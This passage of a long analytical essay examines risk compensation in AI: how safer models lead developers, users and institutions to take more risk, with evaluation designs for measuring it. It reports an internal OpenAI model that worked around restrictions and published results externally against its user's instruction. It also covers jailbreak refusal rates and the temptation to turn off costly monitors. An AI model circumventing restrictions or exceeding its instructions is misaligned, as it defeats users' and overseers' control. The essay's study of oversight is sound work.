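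Companies also use unreleased models themselves, and as an Anthropic spokesperson told Mills, "Keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe." Anthropic's staff used Model 2 "heavily" for coding and other work. The Next Web's *OpenAI and Anthropic keep warning about AI risks, then releasing bigger models* reports that by May 2026, Claude had written more than 80% of the code Anthropic was adding to its own software. A company can therefore be cautious about what it sells while relying more and more on AI to build the next model.

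A stock of unreleased models could make risk compensation faster. If a company has to build a stronger model before it can take more risk, the public benefits from safer models in the meantime. But a company that already has the stronger model could release it within weeks of finding a good enough safeguard. It is therefore more plausible than it was in 2024 that added risk will offset a large part of the safety gains, but this is a prediction from theory.

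### What better safeguards allowed OpenAI to release

OpenAI's Astra comes closest to the developer's row in the first table. In August 2026, OpenAI delayed the model because it might have reached a "critical" level of skill at cyberattacks. On 1 September, OpenAI confirmed in *Path to Astra* (2026) that Astra was its first model to reach that level, but said that new safeguards had reduced the risk enough for release.

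Some of the safety gains were large. In tests, Astra failed to refuse 8.5% of requests designed to get round its safeguards, compared with 41% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. If real attackers had the same success rates, they would have to try nearly five times as often, or do nearly five times as much harm with each success, to cancel the gain.

Either is possible. Astra is much better at finding and exploiting security flaws, and in one test it found and used two that were previously unknown. Attackers also learn from failure, so a fixed set of test requests may overstate the protection. But OpenAI initially limited the most advanced cyber functions to a small group of testers, which reduces the number of dangerous uses and the harm they can do.

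To work out how much of the safety gain was offset, we would have to compare the harm since the release with the harm that would have occurred if OpenAI had added the new safeguards to its older model and released nothing stronger. Nobody has estimated the second figure, so the share of the gain that was offset is unknown. Astra is good evidence that better safeguards can lead to the release of a more capable model, but it doesn't show whether the public is less safe as a result.

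Anthropic's changes that week are harder to classify. Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026) reports that the safeguards on Anthropic's updated models would intervene 85% less often on medical or biology questions, after complaints that earlier versions refused legitimate requests. Anthropic gave up no protection if the safeguards had become better at recognising harmless questions, but if it relaxed them because the models seemed safe, that would be risk compensation. To tell which happened, we would need to know the share of dangerous requests the safeguards stopped before and after the change.

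### What happens to the rules when models reach a threshold

AI companies publish safety frameworks that set out which safeguards a model needs at each level of capability. Under *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), OpenAI can release a model with "high" capability only if its safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. A model with "critical" capability also needs such safeguards during development.

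Such a framework can work like Wilde's thermostat. If a company releases a model whenever the remaining risk is below a fixed ceiling, each improvement in safeguards allows it to release a more capable model, until the risk is close to the ceiling again. The company would then trade most of its safety gains for capability while still following the framework. This may be acceptable, but only if the ceiling is low enough, the company can measure the risk, and it doesn't raise the ceiling.

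AI capabilities are getting harder to measure. Anthropic said in August that it was less confident in its assessment of Model 2 than in earlier assessments, because its most concrete tests no longer registered increases in capability.

AI companies can also change the limits they set on risk. OpenAI's 2025 framework lets the company adjust its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first confirm that the risks have changed, announce the adjustment, and judge that the adjustment won't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. As Astra approached the critical level in August 2026, OpenAI said it was rewriting the framework. According to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026), most of the document dated from 2023, when many of the dangers were still theoretical.

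At least some of OpenAI's changes since then are stricter. The company's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published in September, says that developers should have to document the safety of a frontier training run like the one used for Astra before continuing it.

Anthropic's record is more contested. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* explains that the first version of the company's Responsible Scaling Policy, from 2023, committed it to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate protections in place before its models reached the next level. Anthropic substantially rewrote the policy in February 2026 and said the new version kept what had worked and made its decisions more transparent and accountable. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz reports in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many close observers thought the company had broken its commitments. The Wall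 Street Journal said in a headline that Anthropic had dialled them back, and attributed the change to competition.

Anthropic revised the policy four more times by July. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists new thresholds for automated AI research and for biological and chemical weapons. A changed threshold could be looser, stricter or just clearer. One way to find out is to apply the old rules to each new model and see whether the company could still have released it.

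Reaching a threshold has not always led to bolder behaviour. On 10 November, Anthropic said in a stock-market filing that it had met its threshold for AI speeding up AI research. According to the filing, as quoted in *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026), the company based this on what it expected from future models, not on what it had observed in current ones. Less than three weeks later, it paused its general releases, though the timing alone can't show that one led to the other.

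These revisions are weak evidence of risk compensation. Neither company said it was relaxing its rules because its models had become safer. Competition, and thresholds that no longer fitted the models, explain the changes at least as well.

### Standards that slip without a decision

An institution can also become less safe without deciding to take more risk. The sociologist Diane Vaughan studied how NASA came to launch the space shuttle Challenger on a cold morning in January 1986. A joint in a booster rocket failed, and the shuttle broke apart soon after launch, killing all seven people on board. Rubber seals called O-rings were supposed to stop hot gas from escaping through the joints. The design did not allow for any damage to these seals, but the gas had damaged some of them on earlier flights. The shuttle had come back safely each time, and engineers and managers came to accept some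 damage as normal.

Vaughan called this gradual acceptance the normalisation of deviance. *Unsafe at any AUC* (Kroll, Smart and colleagues, 2026), which draws lessons for AI from past disasters, points out that some people at NASA and its contractors knew the seals could fail, but that conditions in and around the organisation had obscured the danger.

NASA had no safety gain to trade, so this was not risk compensation. According to Vaughan, the managers compared each decision with the previous one, which had turned out well, and did not knowingly gamble with the crew's lives.

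A run of successes can be weak evidence of safety. The space shuttle Challenger was destroyed on the shuttle programme's 25th flight. If every flight had carried a 4% chance of disaster, there would still have been a 38% chance that the first 24 all succeeded. Likewise, a firm whose AI agent has caused no serious accident in 24 weeks can't rule out a 4% weekly risk.

Records can help distinguish a deliberate trade from a gradual decline in standards. A hospital making a trade might write that its AI now misses half as many cancers, so one radiologist will read each scan instead of two. A hospital whose standards are slipping might let one scan go unread on a busy night, then a whole shift's scans, and justify each exception by the lack of harm from the last.

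The remedies differ as well. Making the hospital pay for missed cancers could change a deliberate trade. That would do less to help staff who don't realise their standards have slipped, because they need someone to point it out. Kroll and colleagues recommend senior safety roles, honest reviews of near misses, and rewards for "curmudgeons" who keep looking for faults.

AI developers could become lax in the same way. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, reports that OpenAI's new monitoring adds about 20% to the computing it needs. If the monitors find nothing serious for a year, turning some of them off may seem like a harmless way to save money. So far the Hugging Face incident has made OpenAI more cautious, but the pressure to save money will continue after people forget the incident.

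### When organisations cut human review

In two cases from earlier sections, institutions reduced human checks because of good results. In the Swedish breast screening trial, radiologists did fewer readings and found more cancers. Anthropic replaced most of Claude Code's permission prompts after an automated check blocked many more dangerous commands than people had refused. Both replaced one form of checking with another and measured how well the new one worked. An organisation that does this can reduce human checks without making the process more dangerous.

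The software company whose developers doubled their output is a less reassuring case, because people there reviewed a smaller share of code changes than before. But as noted earlier, the reviewers' overload is a better explanation for this than a decision to take more risk because of a safety gain.

Organisations can also use good results from one job to justify a riskier one. When Boeing added a new subsystem to its 737 MAX-8 airliner, it argued to regulators that the subsystem's success in a military tanker was enough evidence that it was safe. According to Kroll and colleagues, the airliner's version differed in key ways that Boeing did not explain to pilots, and a series of fatal accidents followed. A company could make the same mistake by moving a chatbot from questions about opening hours to questions about medication, where mistakes could do more harm and the old error rate may no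 longer apply.

Boeing was also under business pressure, so even this case doesn't isolate the effect of a good safety record. The evidence that organisations take more risks when their AI gets safer is only suggestive, because none of these cases compares an organisation whose AI improved with a similar one whose AI did not.

### Could safer AI lead governments to relax?

Guest and colleagues describe how this might happen. Safety techniques could make today's systems well behaved but fail on more capable ones. If the public and officials concluded that AI in general was safe, officials might not pass the rules that future systems would need.

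Guest and colleagues give the example of Sydney, the erratic early version of Microsoft's Bing chatbot. Microsoft could apparently have made it behave better with existing methods. But its failures made more people aware of the problem without doing much harm, so they think it may have been good for the world that Microsoft didn't fix it in advance. The argument is plausible, but it would be a poor reason to leave known faults in a product that could seriously hurt someone.

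The US government's actions in 2026 don't fit this pattern well. It set up a voluntary review of new models as models became more capable and incidents more frequent. This is consistent with officials responding to danger, and they might relax if the danger seemed to pass, as councils do when they allow building behind a new levee. We would need a period of falling harm to find out.

### What could keep institutions cautious?

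Liability can narrow the dangerous valley. In the earlier example, the company ignored most of the harm because it could lose no more than $50 billion. Suppose the law required it to insure against another $250 billion in harm, at a premium that matched the risk. It would then release the model only if the chance of catastrophe were below about 3.3% (10 ÷ 300), much closer to society's threshold of 2%.

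But insurance can create moral hazard if the insurer can't see how carefully a firm checks its AI. Insurers may also refuse to cover a loss large enough to bankrupt them.

Guest and colleagues recommend licensing, which would let a regulator block a release that was good for the company but bad for society. They also recommend outside audits, because auditors have less reason than developers to find that a system is safe. But Kroll and colleagues warn that organisations can treat risk checks as an end in themselves. For example, an audit that only confirms a hospital has a review policy won't reveal that its staff have stopped following it.

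Professional rules can stop people from reducing their checks as a tool improves. A lawyer who must verify every citation has the same duty whether the AI invents one in ten or one in a thousand. If lawyers obey the rule, their clients get the whole safety gain, though the checking may eventually take more time than it is worth.

Organisations that are slow to change their procedures keep safety gains for longer, even when no rule requires them to. But developers can remove this delay by changing default settings, as Anthropic did with permission prompts.

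Employees can restrain a company too. Several senior safety staff left OpenAI in 2026, and Andrew Freedman, co-founder of the AI safety nonprofit Fathom, told Axios that more researchers would have left if the company had not paused some of its work. He said that how long such pauses last would depend on market pressure and on how hard it is for companies to verify that their models are safe. OpenAI and Anthropic were then preparing to sell shares to the public.

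## Does gradual release make risk compensation more or less likely?

A company can release its models in small steps to avoid both a long pause and a sudden jump. Researchers could test whether this leads to more risk compensation by giving some users an AI improvement all at once and others the same improvement gradually. Nobody has done this, so the case for and against small steps rests on theory and on evidence from particular releases.

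A developer can release AI gradually by making each model only slightly more capable than the last, or by giving a new model to a few people before everyone else, which researchers call staged release. A release can be gradual in one way and not the other. For example, a company could give a far more powerful model to 50 employees, or a barely improved one to all its customers at once.

### The case for small steps

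OpenAI expects AI to keep improving gradually. If it does, each model's problems will resemble those of the next, and people can use the current model to learn how to make the next one safe. OpenAI also says lessons from earlier models are "useful but not definitive" for later ones. It accepts that some future models may be too risky for general release. It might limit those to trusted users, or release tools the AI has developed instead of the AI itself.

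In *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI*, Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues (2024) explain how society could use the extra time to adapt. They define adaptation as reducing the harm that a given AI capability is likely to cause, without changing the capability or how widely it spreads. In one of their examples, a criminal uses AI to write emails that trick a company's staff into giving away access. The company can make staff contact details harder to find, train staff to recognise such emails, and plant false documents on its servers to limit the damage from a break-in.

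Adaptation like this can be slow. Bernardi and colleagues point out that society took decades to act against smoking after people widely understood the harm. They therefore recommend staged release, but doubt developers can hold a capability back forever. Training OpenAI's language model GPT-3 cost at least $4.6 million in computing in 2020, and two years later another company claimed to offer the same performance for a tenth of that. As costs fall, more developers can build a given model, and some will release it without safeguards.

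But extra time also gives people longer to become less careful. Bernardi and colleagues say that adaptation usually benefits from deliberate planning, whereas trust can grow without any. Staff might spend a year learning to spot AI-written scams and, in that same year, stop reading the drafts their own AI tool writes. Bernardi and colleagues describe a similar danger for whole societies. Without anyone intending harm, institutions could hand more and more decisions to AI because it seems cheaper or better, until people can no longer oversee the results.

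Gradual release may at least slow the response to a safety gain. Evans found that drivers respond to changes they can feel, such as better brakes, but not to ones they can't perceive. By the same reasoning, staff might not react if their AI tool's error rate fell from 10% to 9.5% one month and to 9% the next, but they would probably notice if it halved overnight. They may well notice the total improvement eventually, but until then the firm keeps more of the safety gain.

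### What limited use of a long-running model revealed

The best evidence that use reveals problems comes from OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026), which describes the company's limited, monitored internal use of a model it designed to work on its own for very long periods. Earlier models usually stopped and returned to the user when they ran into a restriction, but this one often kept trying and sometimes found a way around it. In one case it published results outside the company, although its user had told it to share them only internally.

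OpenAI's existing tests had missed these failures, so the company paused access. It built new tests from the failures, trained the model to remember its instructions during long tasks, and added a monitor that follows the whole series of actions and can pause a session. It then replayed a small set of situations where the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions, and OpenAI judged the ones they missed to be low severity. The company restored limited access, and several weeks later it said it had seen no serious circumvention of the safeguards.

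This is good evidence for staged release, but not for small increases in capability. If OpenAI had released the model to the public immediately, many more people would have encountered the same failures before anyone had built the monitor. But even limited use had effects that OpenAI could not fully undo. Although the company quickly withdrew the submission, several outsiders saw the published results and used them in their own work. That did little harm, but the effects of a stolen password or a cyberattack would be just as hard to undo.

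OpenAI's account doesn't show whether anyone compensated for the new safeguards. Employees who know that a monitor can pause a dangerous session have a reason to watch less closely, and the company published no figures on how closely they watched before and after. OpenAI made the safeguards deliberately cautious at first and has been adjusting them to interrupt people less often, which it says it is doing without weakening them.

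### When no single step prompts a review

Small steps can add up to a large risk that nobody has decided to accept. Suppose a firm reviews its safeguards whenever a change raises expected harm by at least 25%. Ten changes that each raise it by 10% would multiply expected harm by 2.6 without triggering a review, while a single jump to that level would trigger one. OpenAI found a similar problem in its model's long sessions, where each action could look acceptable but the series led to something the user would not have approved, so its monitor checks the whole session. Similarly, the firm could compare expected harm after each change with its level a year earlier, instead of its level just before the change.

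Robert Trager, who worked on the models of technology races described earlier, said that iterative deployment works best when a company releases AI models very often and changes little each time. In *OpenAI's ex-policy lead accuses the company of 'rewriting' its AI safety history*, Nolan (2025) reports that Trager doubted OpenAI could rely on this because some of its systems might differ a lot from earlier ones. The long-running model supports his point because it responded to restrictions in a way earlier models had not.

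Hamza Chaudhry of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with AI risks, told Nolan that gradual rollouts may expose the world to harmful capabilities before developers have fully dealt with them. He called OpenAI's approach "reckless experimenting on the public". This objection is strong when the public are the first to use a model outside the company's tests. It applies less to a model that only a few monitored employees can use, although outsiders can still be affected.

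Critics also disagree with OpenAI about what its earlier releases showed. When the company announced GPT-2 in February 2019, it withheld the full model because it feared misuse. Many academic researchers thought these fears were overblown, and some people suspected a publicity stunt. OpenAI then released a partial version, and the full model months later. In a more recent safety statement, the company described this as "outsized caution" from a time when it expected advanced AI to arrive suddenly.

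Miles Brundage, OpenAI's former head of policy research, had been closely involved in the discussions about GPT-2's release and accused the company of rewriting history. He said it had released the model incrementally and shared lessons at each step, just as it now recommends, and that none of its caution depended on expecting a sudden jump. The order of the releases supports him on the first point. The evidence about motives is mostly his word against OpenAI's, and the company did not respond to Nolan's request for comment.

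Brundage worried more about the burden of proof. He thought the statement treated concerns as alarmist and implied that "you need overwhelming evidence of imminent dangers to act on them". When a release goes well, the company may have been too cautious, its caution may have worked, or it may have been lucky. If it always assumes it was too cautious, it will take a little more risk each time, much as NASA did before the Challenger disaster. OpenAI doesn't always act this way, as its decision to delay Astra shows.

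### How much can a user learn from 750 uneventful sessions?

A single user has far less evidence than a company. Anthropic found that people with 750 sessions of experience used auto-approve in over 40% of sessions. If an AI agent did serious damage at random in one session out of every 1,000, each of these users would have about a 47% chance (0.999^750) of having seen no damage.

At 95% confidence, 750 sessions without a failure rule out only failure rates above about 1 in 250. At that rate, a user would still have about a 5% chance of seeing no failures in 750 sessions. Ruling out rates above 1 in 1,000 would take about 3,000 sessions without a failure, or about 600 days at five sessions a day.

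By the time a user has had 750 clean sessions, the developer will probably have replaced the model several times. If the sessions were spread evenly over five versions, only 150 were with the latest one, and 150 clean sessions rule out only failure rates above about 2%. The older sessions are still useful evidence if the versions are alike, but the user can't easily tell how alike they are. A new version could also be safer than the old ones, in which case the record makes it look worse than it is.

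Moving to a riskier task also makes the record less reassuring, even if the failure rate stays the same. At a rate of 0.4%, the average loss per session is 40 cents if a failure means $100 of repeated work, but $200 if it destroys data worth $50,000. The agent may also fail more often on the new task, and sessions on the old task are weak evidence of how often it will.

Real records can look better than they should, because people miss some failures. If users noticed only half of them, about 69% would notice none in 750 sessions. People who suffer a failure may also stop using the agent. If users noticed every failure but half of those affected stopped using it, 64% of the remaining users would have had no failures. Experienced users may therefore be more trusting partly because many of those who had failures have left.

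The developer can learn much more than any one user by combining its users' experience. If 10,000 people each ran 750 sessions, there would be about 7,500 failures, yet about 4,700 people would have seen none. The developer could use the failures to improve the agent or to warn everyone about them. If it did neither, gradual release would make nearly half of its users more confident without making them safer.

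### Sweden's sudden switch

A large, visible change can make people more careful, at least for a while. On 3 September 1967, all of Sweden's traffic moved from the left side of the road to the right, and Iceland later made the same switch. *User Responses to Changes in Traffic Systems* reports that road deaths dropped substantially in both countries, although people there had expected the roads to be more dangerous at first.

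In a talk reported in Commercial Motor's *Adams* (1987), the geographer John Adams said the Swedish switch had produced a "national false sense of insecurity". He thought dire warnings in the press and on television had frightened people into driving with the utmost care. In *Does risk homoeostasis theory have implications for road safety*, Wilde, Robertson and Pless discuss the explanation mentioned earlier, that this caution faded with experience.

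Writers often repeat a figure from a 1985 book by Adams, that motor insurance claims fell by 40% after Sweden switched to right-hand driving and returned to normal over the next six weeks. Baldwin, an American highway official who was in Stockholm for the switch, describes a less dramatic change in *Sweden Changes to Right-Hand Driving*. He gives no insurance figures, but reports that in the first two months, fatal accidents were far below average for the time of year and total accidents were about average. If claims had fallen by 40% and then recovered steadily over six weeks, they would have been about 14% below normal over the two months. Both accounts could still be right, because insurance claims and recorded accidents measure different things.

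Fear was one of several reasons deaths fell. The government cut speed limits, for example from 50 to 40 km/h in towns, and raised several again by the end of October. Nearly 150,000 volunteers stood at busy crossings to help pedestrians.

The switch itself may also have made the roads safer. Almost all Swedish cars already had the steering wheel on the left, so while Sweden drove on the left, drivers sat beside the kerb and had a poor view for overtaking. *The causal effect of wrong-hand drive vehicles on road safety* (Roesel, 2017) compared Sweden with other European countries, matching them on their accident figures after 1967, and estimated that driving on the right had cut the risk of accidents, injuries and deaths by about 30%.

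If Roesel is right, the switch had a lasting benefit. Popular Science reports that total road deaths later rose slowly, but that deaths per 100,000 cars kept falling. In the same article, the road-safety researcher Christina Rudin-Brown points to risk compensation, which could explain why accidents did not fall further. But Roesel matched the countries on the years after the switch, so his estimate should already include any lasting change in how Swedes drove. Drivers seem to have offset at most part of the gain.

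Sweden's experience suggests that a sudden change can make people careful and that some of this care wears off, but it is only a loose guide to AI. Swedes expected the roads to become more dangerous, whereas companies usually advertise a new AI model as an improvement, so users may trust it more from the first day. Swedish officials also had four years to prepare. Drivers on the wrong side of the road would usually find out at once, but an AI model's mistakes can stay hidden for months.

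Sweden's switch to right-hand traffic is a better guide to changes that people can't safely make gradually. The country could hardly have let some drivers keep left while others kept right. Baldwin reports that the planners also decided against letting people practise beforehand. In simulations, drivers who tried right-hand traffic and then went back to the left made more mistakes than drivers who had never tried it. Similarly, an employee who switches between an AI agent that asks before deleting files and one that doesn't might forget which one they are using.

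### Small steps, large steps and pauses

| Approach | What people learn | How trust moves | How bad the worst failure can be |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small steps | Much about common failures, little about rare ones | Tends to rise with each uneventful month | Often limited, but a small change can have large effects and many small ones can add up |
| Large steps | Little from use before release, then a lot at once | Can rise or fall suddenly, depending on what people expect | Potentially very bad, as many people use untested abilities at the same time |
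| Pauses | Nothing new from use of the paused model, but there is time to study past failures | May fall when the pause begins and rise when it ends | Small for a model nobody is using, but other models stay in use |

Small steps work best when failures are common enough to detect, mild enough to recover from, and visible to a developer that can withdraw the model. AI-written replies to customers mostly meet these conditions. Staged release makes small steps safer still. Suppose an agent handles a million sessions a day, and a new version fails in one in 1,000. If the developer gives the new version to 1% of users, it will cause about ten failures on the first day instead of 1,000.

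Staged release is much less useful for finding rare disasters. If the new version caused a catastrophe once in a million sessions, it would take 100 days on average for one to occur among that 1% of users. The developer would probably have released it to everyone by then. And if a single session could do enormous damage, limiting the number of users would make a catastrophe less likely but no less severe.

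A large step makes more sense when the halfway stage is dangerous, as it would have been when Sweden switched to driving on the right, or when an institution reviews its safeguards only after a change it can't ignore. A hospital might be safer if it moved to a new AI system on an announced day, with extra staff on duty, than if each ward drifted into using it. But the hospital would need to test the system thoroughly beforehand, and it should be able to go back to the old one if the new one fails.

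The case for a pause is stronger when the first serious failure could be irreversible, or when a model has already failed in ways its developer doesn't yet understand. OpenAI's long-running model met the second condition. A pause achieves little if nobody uses the time to fix the problem. It also protects the public less if other companies keep releasing similar models, which becomes more likely as the cost of building them falls.

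A pause doesn't prevent risk compensation either. When a model returns with better safeguards, users can respond to the real gain in safety by taking more risks, and publicity around the pause makes them more likely to notice that gain. Developers monitoring changes in user behaviour should therefore pay particular attention to the months after access resumes.

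## How should AI evaluations account for changes in behaviour?

Before releasing a new model, a developer usually gives the old and new versions the same tasks and counts the mistakes. Suppose the supplier of the firm's AI tool does this with 1,000 customer questions, and the error rate falls from 10% to 5%. The supplier chose the questions and how many to ask, nobody checked the answers before the supplier scored them, and no customer lost anything from a wrong one. The test therefore measures p in the earlier formula, but not N, c or L.

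This is a good way to measure the model itself, just as a blinded trial is a good way to measure a drug's effect on the body. The result is misleading when the supplier uses it to forecast that half as many customers will get a wrong reply. That forecast is right only if staff check as carefully as before and use the tool as often for the same kind of work. If they give the new tool harder questions, p itself may turn out higher.

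### Testing people and AI together

*Sociotechnical Safety Evaluation of Generative AI Systems* (Weidinger, Rauh and colleagues, 2023) proposed testing AI at three levels. For misinformation, a developer would test how often the model makes false statements, whether people who use it believe them, and what happens to public knowledge when millions of people use it. For the firm, the equivalent tests would measure how often a draft is wrong, how often an employee sends it anyway, and what happens when thousands of firms use the same tool. Risk compensation begins at the second level, where tests were rare. A survey cited in *Toward an evaluation science for generative AI systems* (Weidinger, Raji and colleagues, 2025) found that, as of December 2023, fewer than 6% of generative AI evaluations took account of how people interact with the AI.

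*Towards Interactive Evaluations for Interaction Harms in Human-AI Systems* (Ibrahim, Huang and colleagues, 2024) criticises most tests for scoring single replies, treating all users as alike, and measuring what a model writes instead of how it affects people. The paper recommends recording what people do while using the AI, such as how often they revise its work, and whether they follow its advice afterwards. To save money, it suggests that once experiments have linked a model's behaviour to an effect on people, developers can test for that behaviour without recruiting anyone. Testing the model alone would work less well for risk compensation, because people might check two equally accurate models very differently, depending on what they had heard about them.

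The newer proposal *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* would test how much an AI helps people carry out malicious tasks, but risk compensation mostly concerns well-meaning people who take less care. *Benchmarked Yet Not Measured* (2026) is more relevant because it examines 28 cases in which AI did well on standard tests but disappointed in use, and recommends tracking what happens to users over time.

Self-reports are a poor substitute for observing whether people check what AI tells them. In *Safety Nudges* (2026), researchers added risk warnings to chatbot conversations. Participants could then choose more than one answer about their behaviour: 32 reported asking more follow-up questions, 19 reported checking other sources, and 20 said they carried on largely as usual. The researchers acknowledge that they can't tell whether any of these habits began with the warnings. *From Trust to Appropriate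 Reliance* (2026) reviews 22 studies that used behavioural measures to assess whether people relied on AI too much or too little.

### Can researchers predict the response?

In *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*, Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2025) offer a way to evaluate designs without testing every one on people. In their fact-checking experiment, an AI estimated the probability that each statement was true, and they measured how often people judged a statement correctly after seeing each probability. They could use these figures to predict accuracy under any scheme that shows people some of the AI's estimates, hides others, or lets the AI decide alone. They then tested five schemes on people, and all five predictions were within 1.6 percentage points of the measured accuracy.

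Suppose people are right 75% of the time when the AI's confidence is 60%, and 90% of the time when its confidence is 95%. If the AI has 95% confidence on half of the statements and 60% on the rest, we would predict that people are right 82.5% of the time overall. If a better AI has 95% confidence on four-fifths of the statements and 60% on the rest, the predicted accuracy rises to 87%.

Agarwal and colleagues used this method to estimate, without a new experiment, what would happen if GPT-5.6 Sol replaced the older GPT-4o. They predicted that people would then add almost nothing to the AI's accuracy. But the forecast holds only if people respond to "60% sure" in the same way whichever AI it comes from, and risk compensation could change their response. If people heard that the new AI was excellent and looked less closely at the doubtful statements, their accuracy on those might fall from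 75% to 65%, which would lower overall accuracy from 87% to 85%. The method seems useful for choosing which designs to try, but a large improvement in the AI would still require a new test with people.

### What governments test now

Government testers concentrate on the models. In the United States, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the standards agency NIST, assesses whether models could help with cyberattacks or with chemical and biological weapons, and how well they resist attacks aimed at AI agents (NIST, 2026). NIST also lists assessments of two Chinese models, DeepSeek V4 Pro and GLM-5.2, and an agreement to support testing when federal agencies buy AI.

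UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, tests for similar dangers but also studies users. It reports that over a third of British people have used AI for emotional support or social interaction. It has also designed a randomised trial of how much AI raises people's productivity on work tasks. None of these projects is designed to show whether people take less care as models get safer. The productivity trial could be adapted to test this by giving some participants an improved model and counting the mistakes each group lets through.

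In *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems*, Rao, Keller and colleagues (2026) at CAISI warn that most tests before release take place in settings that "cannot account for real-world dynamics". The paper draws on three workshops and 87 papers. They include human factors among six things to monitor after release, but list the feedback between people and AI as hard to capture, and how often to monitor as an open question.

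### Separating safety from news of safety

In most launches, the developer both improves the model and announces the improvement. A trial can separate the effects of the two by randomly giving staff the old or the new tool and also randomly telling them either nothing or that the tool now makes half as many mistakes. The table shows hypothetical results for 1,000 replies in each group, counting each wrong reply as a loss of 1.

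| | Staff told nothing | Staff told that mistakes have halved |
|---|---|---|
| Old tool (10% wrong) | Catch 80%, harm 20 | Catch 65%, harm 35 |
| New tool (5% wrong) | Catch 80%, harm 10 | Catch 65%, harm 17.5 |

If nobody tells the staff about the improvement, harm falls from 20 to 10. If they know about it and catch only 65% of mistakes, harm is 17.5 and the offset share is 75%. A supplier that only compared harm before and after the launch would see a fall of 2.5, and couldn't tell whether the tool had barely improved or had improved a lot while staff checked less carefully.

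In the top right group, staff trust an improvement that never happened, and harm rises to 35 wrong replies. This could happen outside a trial if a model did better in the supplier's tests but no better on the firm's own questions. The announcement raises harm by 75% with either tool, which means 15 extra wrong replies with the old tool and 7.5 with the new one.

Researchers would have to deceive this group, so its replies shouldn't go to real customers unless a second person reads them first. Researchers could more honestly tell staff with either tool that they may have received an improved one, but this message is weaker than a normal announcement and would probably have less effect.

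### Following people for months

For at least a month before the change, the firm should record how often staff use the tool, for which tasks, how much a mistake on each task could cost, and what share of mistakes they catch. It should also keep some staff on the old tool throughout, because people may become less careful as they get used to a tool, even if the tool hasn't changed.

Suppose that after six months, staff who kept the old tool and heard nothing catch 75% of mistakes instead of 80%, while those who know they have the new tool catch 60%. Harm with the new tool is 20, the same as before the launch, so a before-and-after study would put the offset share at 100%. But if staff caught 75% of mistakes with either tool, harm would be 25 with the old one and 12.5 with the new one. Measured against the staff who kept the old tool, the offset share is therefore 60%.

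*Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making Over Repeated Algorithm Exposure* (Wang and Baiocchi, 2026) reviewed 274 randomised trials of algorithms that help people make decisions and found that only 51 dealt with how behaviour changes with repeated use. Many trials randomise case by case whether a person sees the algorithm's advice. If a doctor grows careless while using AI for some patients, the habit can carry over to patients for whom the AI is switched off, which biases the comparison.

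Wang and Baiocchi instead recommend starting and stopping the help at different times for different people, while others have it throughout or never. Their design compares an algorithm with no algorithm, but the firm could adapt it to compare two versions of its tool by switching another team to the new version each month. Comparing that team with those still on the old version would show the immediate effect, and comparing it with teams that switched months earlier would show the effect of getting used to the new version. The firm would make both comparisons in the same month, so a busy season would affect every team.

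Some teams would also go back to the old version. If they still caught only 65% of its mistakes, harm would be 35, as in the group that wrongly believed its tool had improved. The firm would learn this without deceiving anyone, but would still need the second reader. It should switch whole teams at once, because colleagues who share an office will talk about which version they have.

Longer trials are practical. In *Long-term Measurements*, Mitchell, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) describe controlled studies of chatbot users that lasted three to twelve weeks. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026) randomly assigned 1,400 American adults to one of three kinds of AI or to none, and those with an AI had 12 conversations with it over three weeks. But Trammell's argument about delay suggests compensation could take even longer to appear.

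### Planting mistakes

The firm sees only the mistakes its staff catch, but it can plant some to measure the share they miss. Anthropic used this method in its experiment with 1,053 testers. The firm could put a wrong refund amount into an occasional draft and automatically block the reply if an employee tried to send it.

A firm can also use planted mistakes to estimate how many real ones got through. Suppose the staff catch 30 real mistakes in one month and 60% of the planted ones. If the two kinds are equally hard to spot, there were about 50 real mistakes (30 ÷ 0.6), and about 20 reached customers. But if the planted mistakes are easier to spot than the real ones and the staff catch 80% of them, the firm will estimate only 37.5 real mistakes, with 7.5 getting through.

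The planted mistakes should therefore resemble ones the tool has made, including those that customers complained about. The firm should keep changing them so that staff don't learn to recognise the test. When Apollo Research tested Anthropic's auto mode, it similarly kept one set of simulated attacks hidden from Anthropic. Planted mistakes must also be rare. In the image-search experiments, people missed a smaller share of targets when targets were common, so planting many mistakes would make staff look more careful than they normally are.

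The firm would need about 140 planted mistakes in each group to tell a catch rate of 80% from one of 65% with reasonable confidence. *RCTs & Human Uplift Studies* (Paskov, Wei and colleagues, 2026) draws on interviews with 16 researchers about their studies of how AI affects human performance. The median study had 110 participants. If the firm divided that many staff among the four groups, each person would have to see about five planted mistakes. In practice the firm would need more planted mistakes, because a careless person is likely to miss several.

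### Counting harm in more than one way

Suppose the firm's tool improves, more staff start using it, and each of them uses it more.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Staff using the tool | 100 | 150 |
| Uses per person | 10 | 16 |
| Error rate | 10% | 5% |
| Share of mistakes caught | 80% | 75% |
| Harm per 100 uses | 2.0 | 1.25 |
| Harm per person using the tool | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Total harm | 20 | 30 |

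Harm falls per use, stays the same per user and rises in total. A supplier could truthfully advertise the first result while a regulator worried about the last, so an evaluation should report all three.

An evaluation should also record who is harmed. In this example the customers bear all the harm, so a study that measured only harm to staff would find none. Ibrahim and colleagues give the similar example of a person who trusts an AI's biased judgement and makes a discriminatory hiring decision. Measures of car crash safety also left out pedestrians and cyclists at first, according to Weidinger and colleagues, but European rules later included them.

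### Using the results to decide on a release

A test of the model alone forecasts the harm if nobody changes their behaviour. A developer or regulator could also ask for the harm given the behaviour seen in the trial, and how much use could grow before harm returned to its old level of 20. The table shows how these figures depend on checking when the new tool has an error rate of 5%.

| Share of mistakes caught | Harm from 1,000 uses | Growth in use that would cancel the gain |
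|---|---|---|
| 80% (no change) | 10 | 100% |
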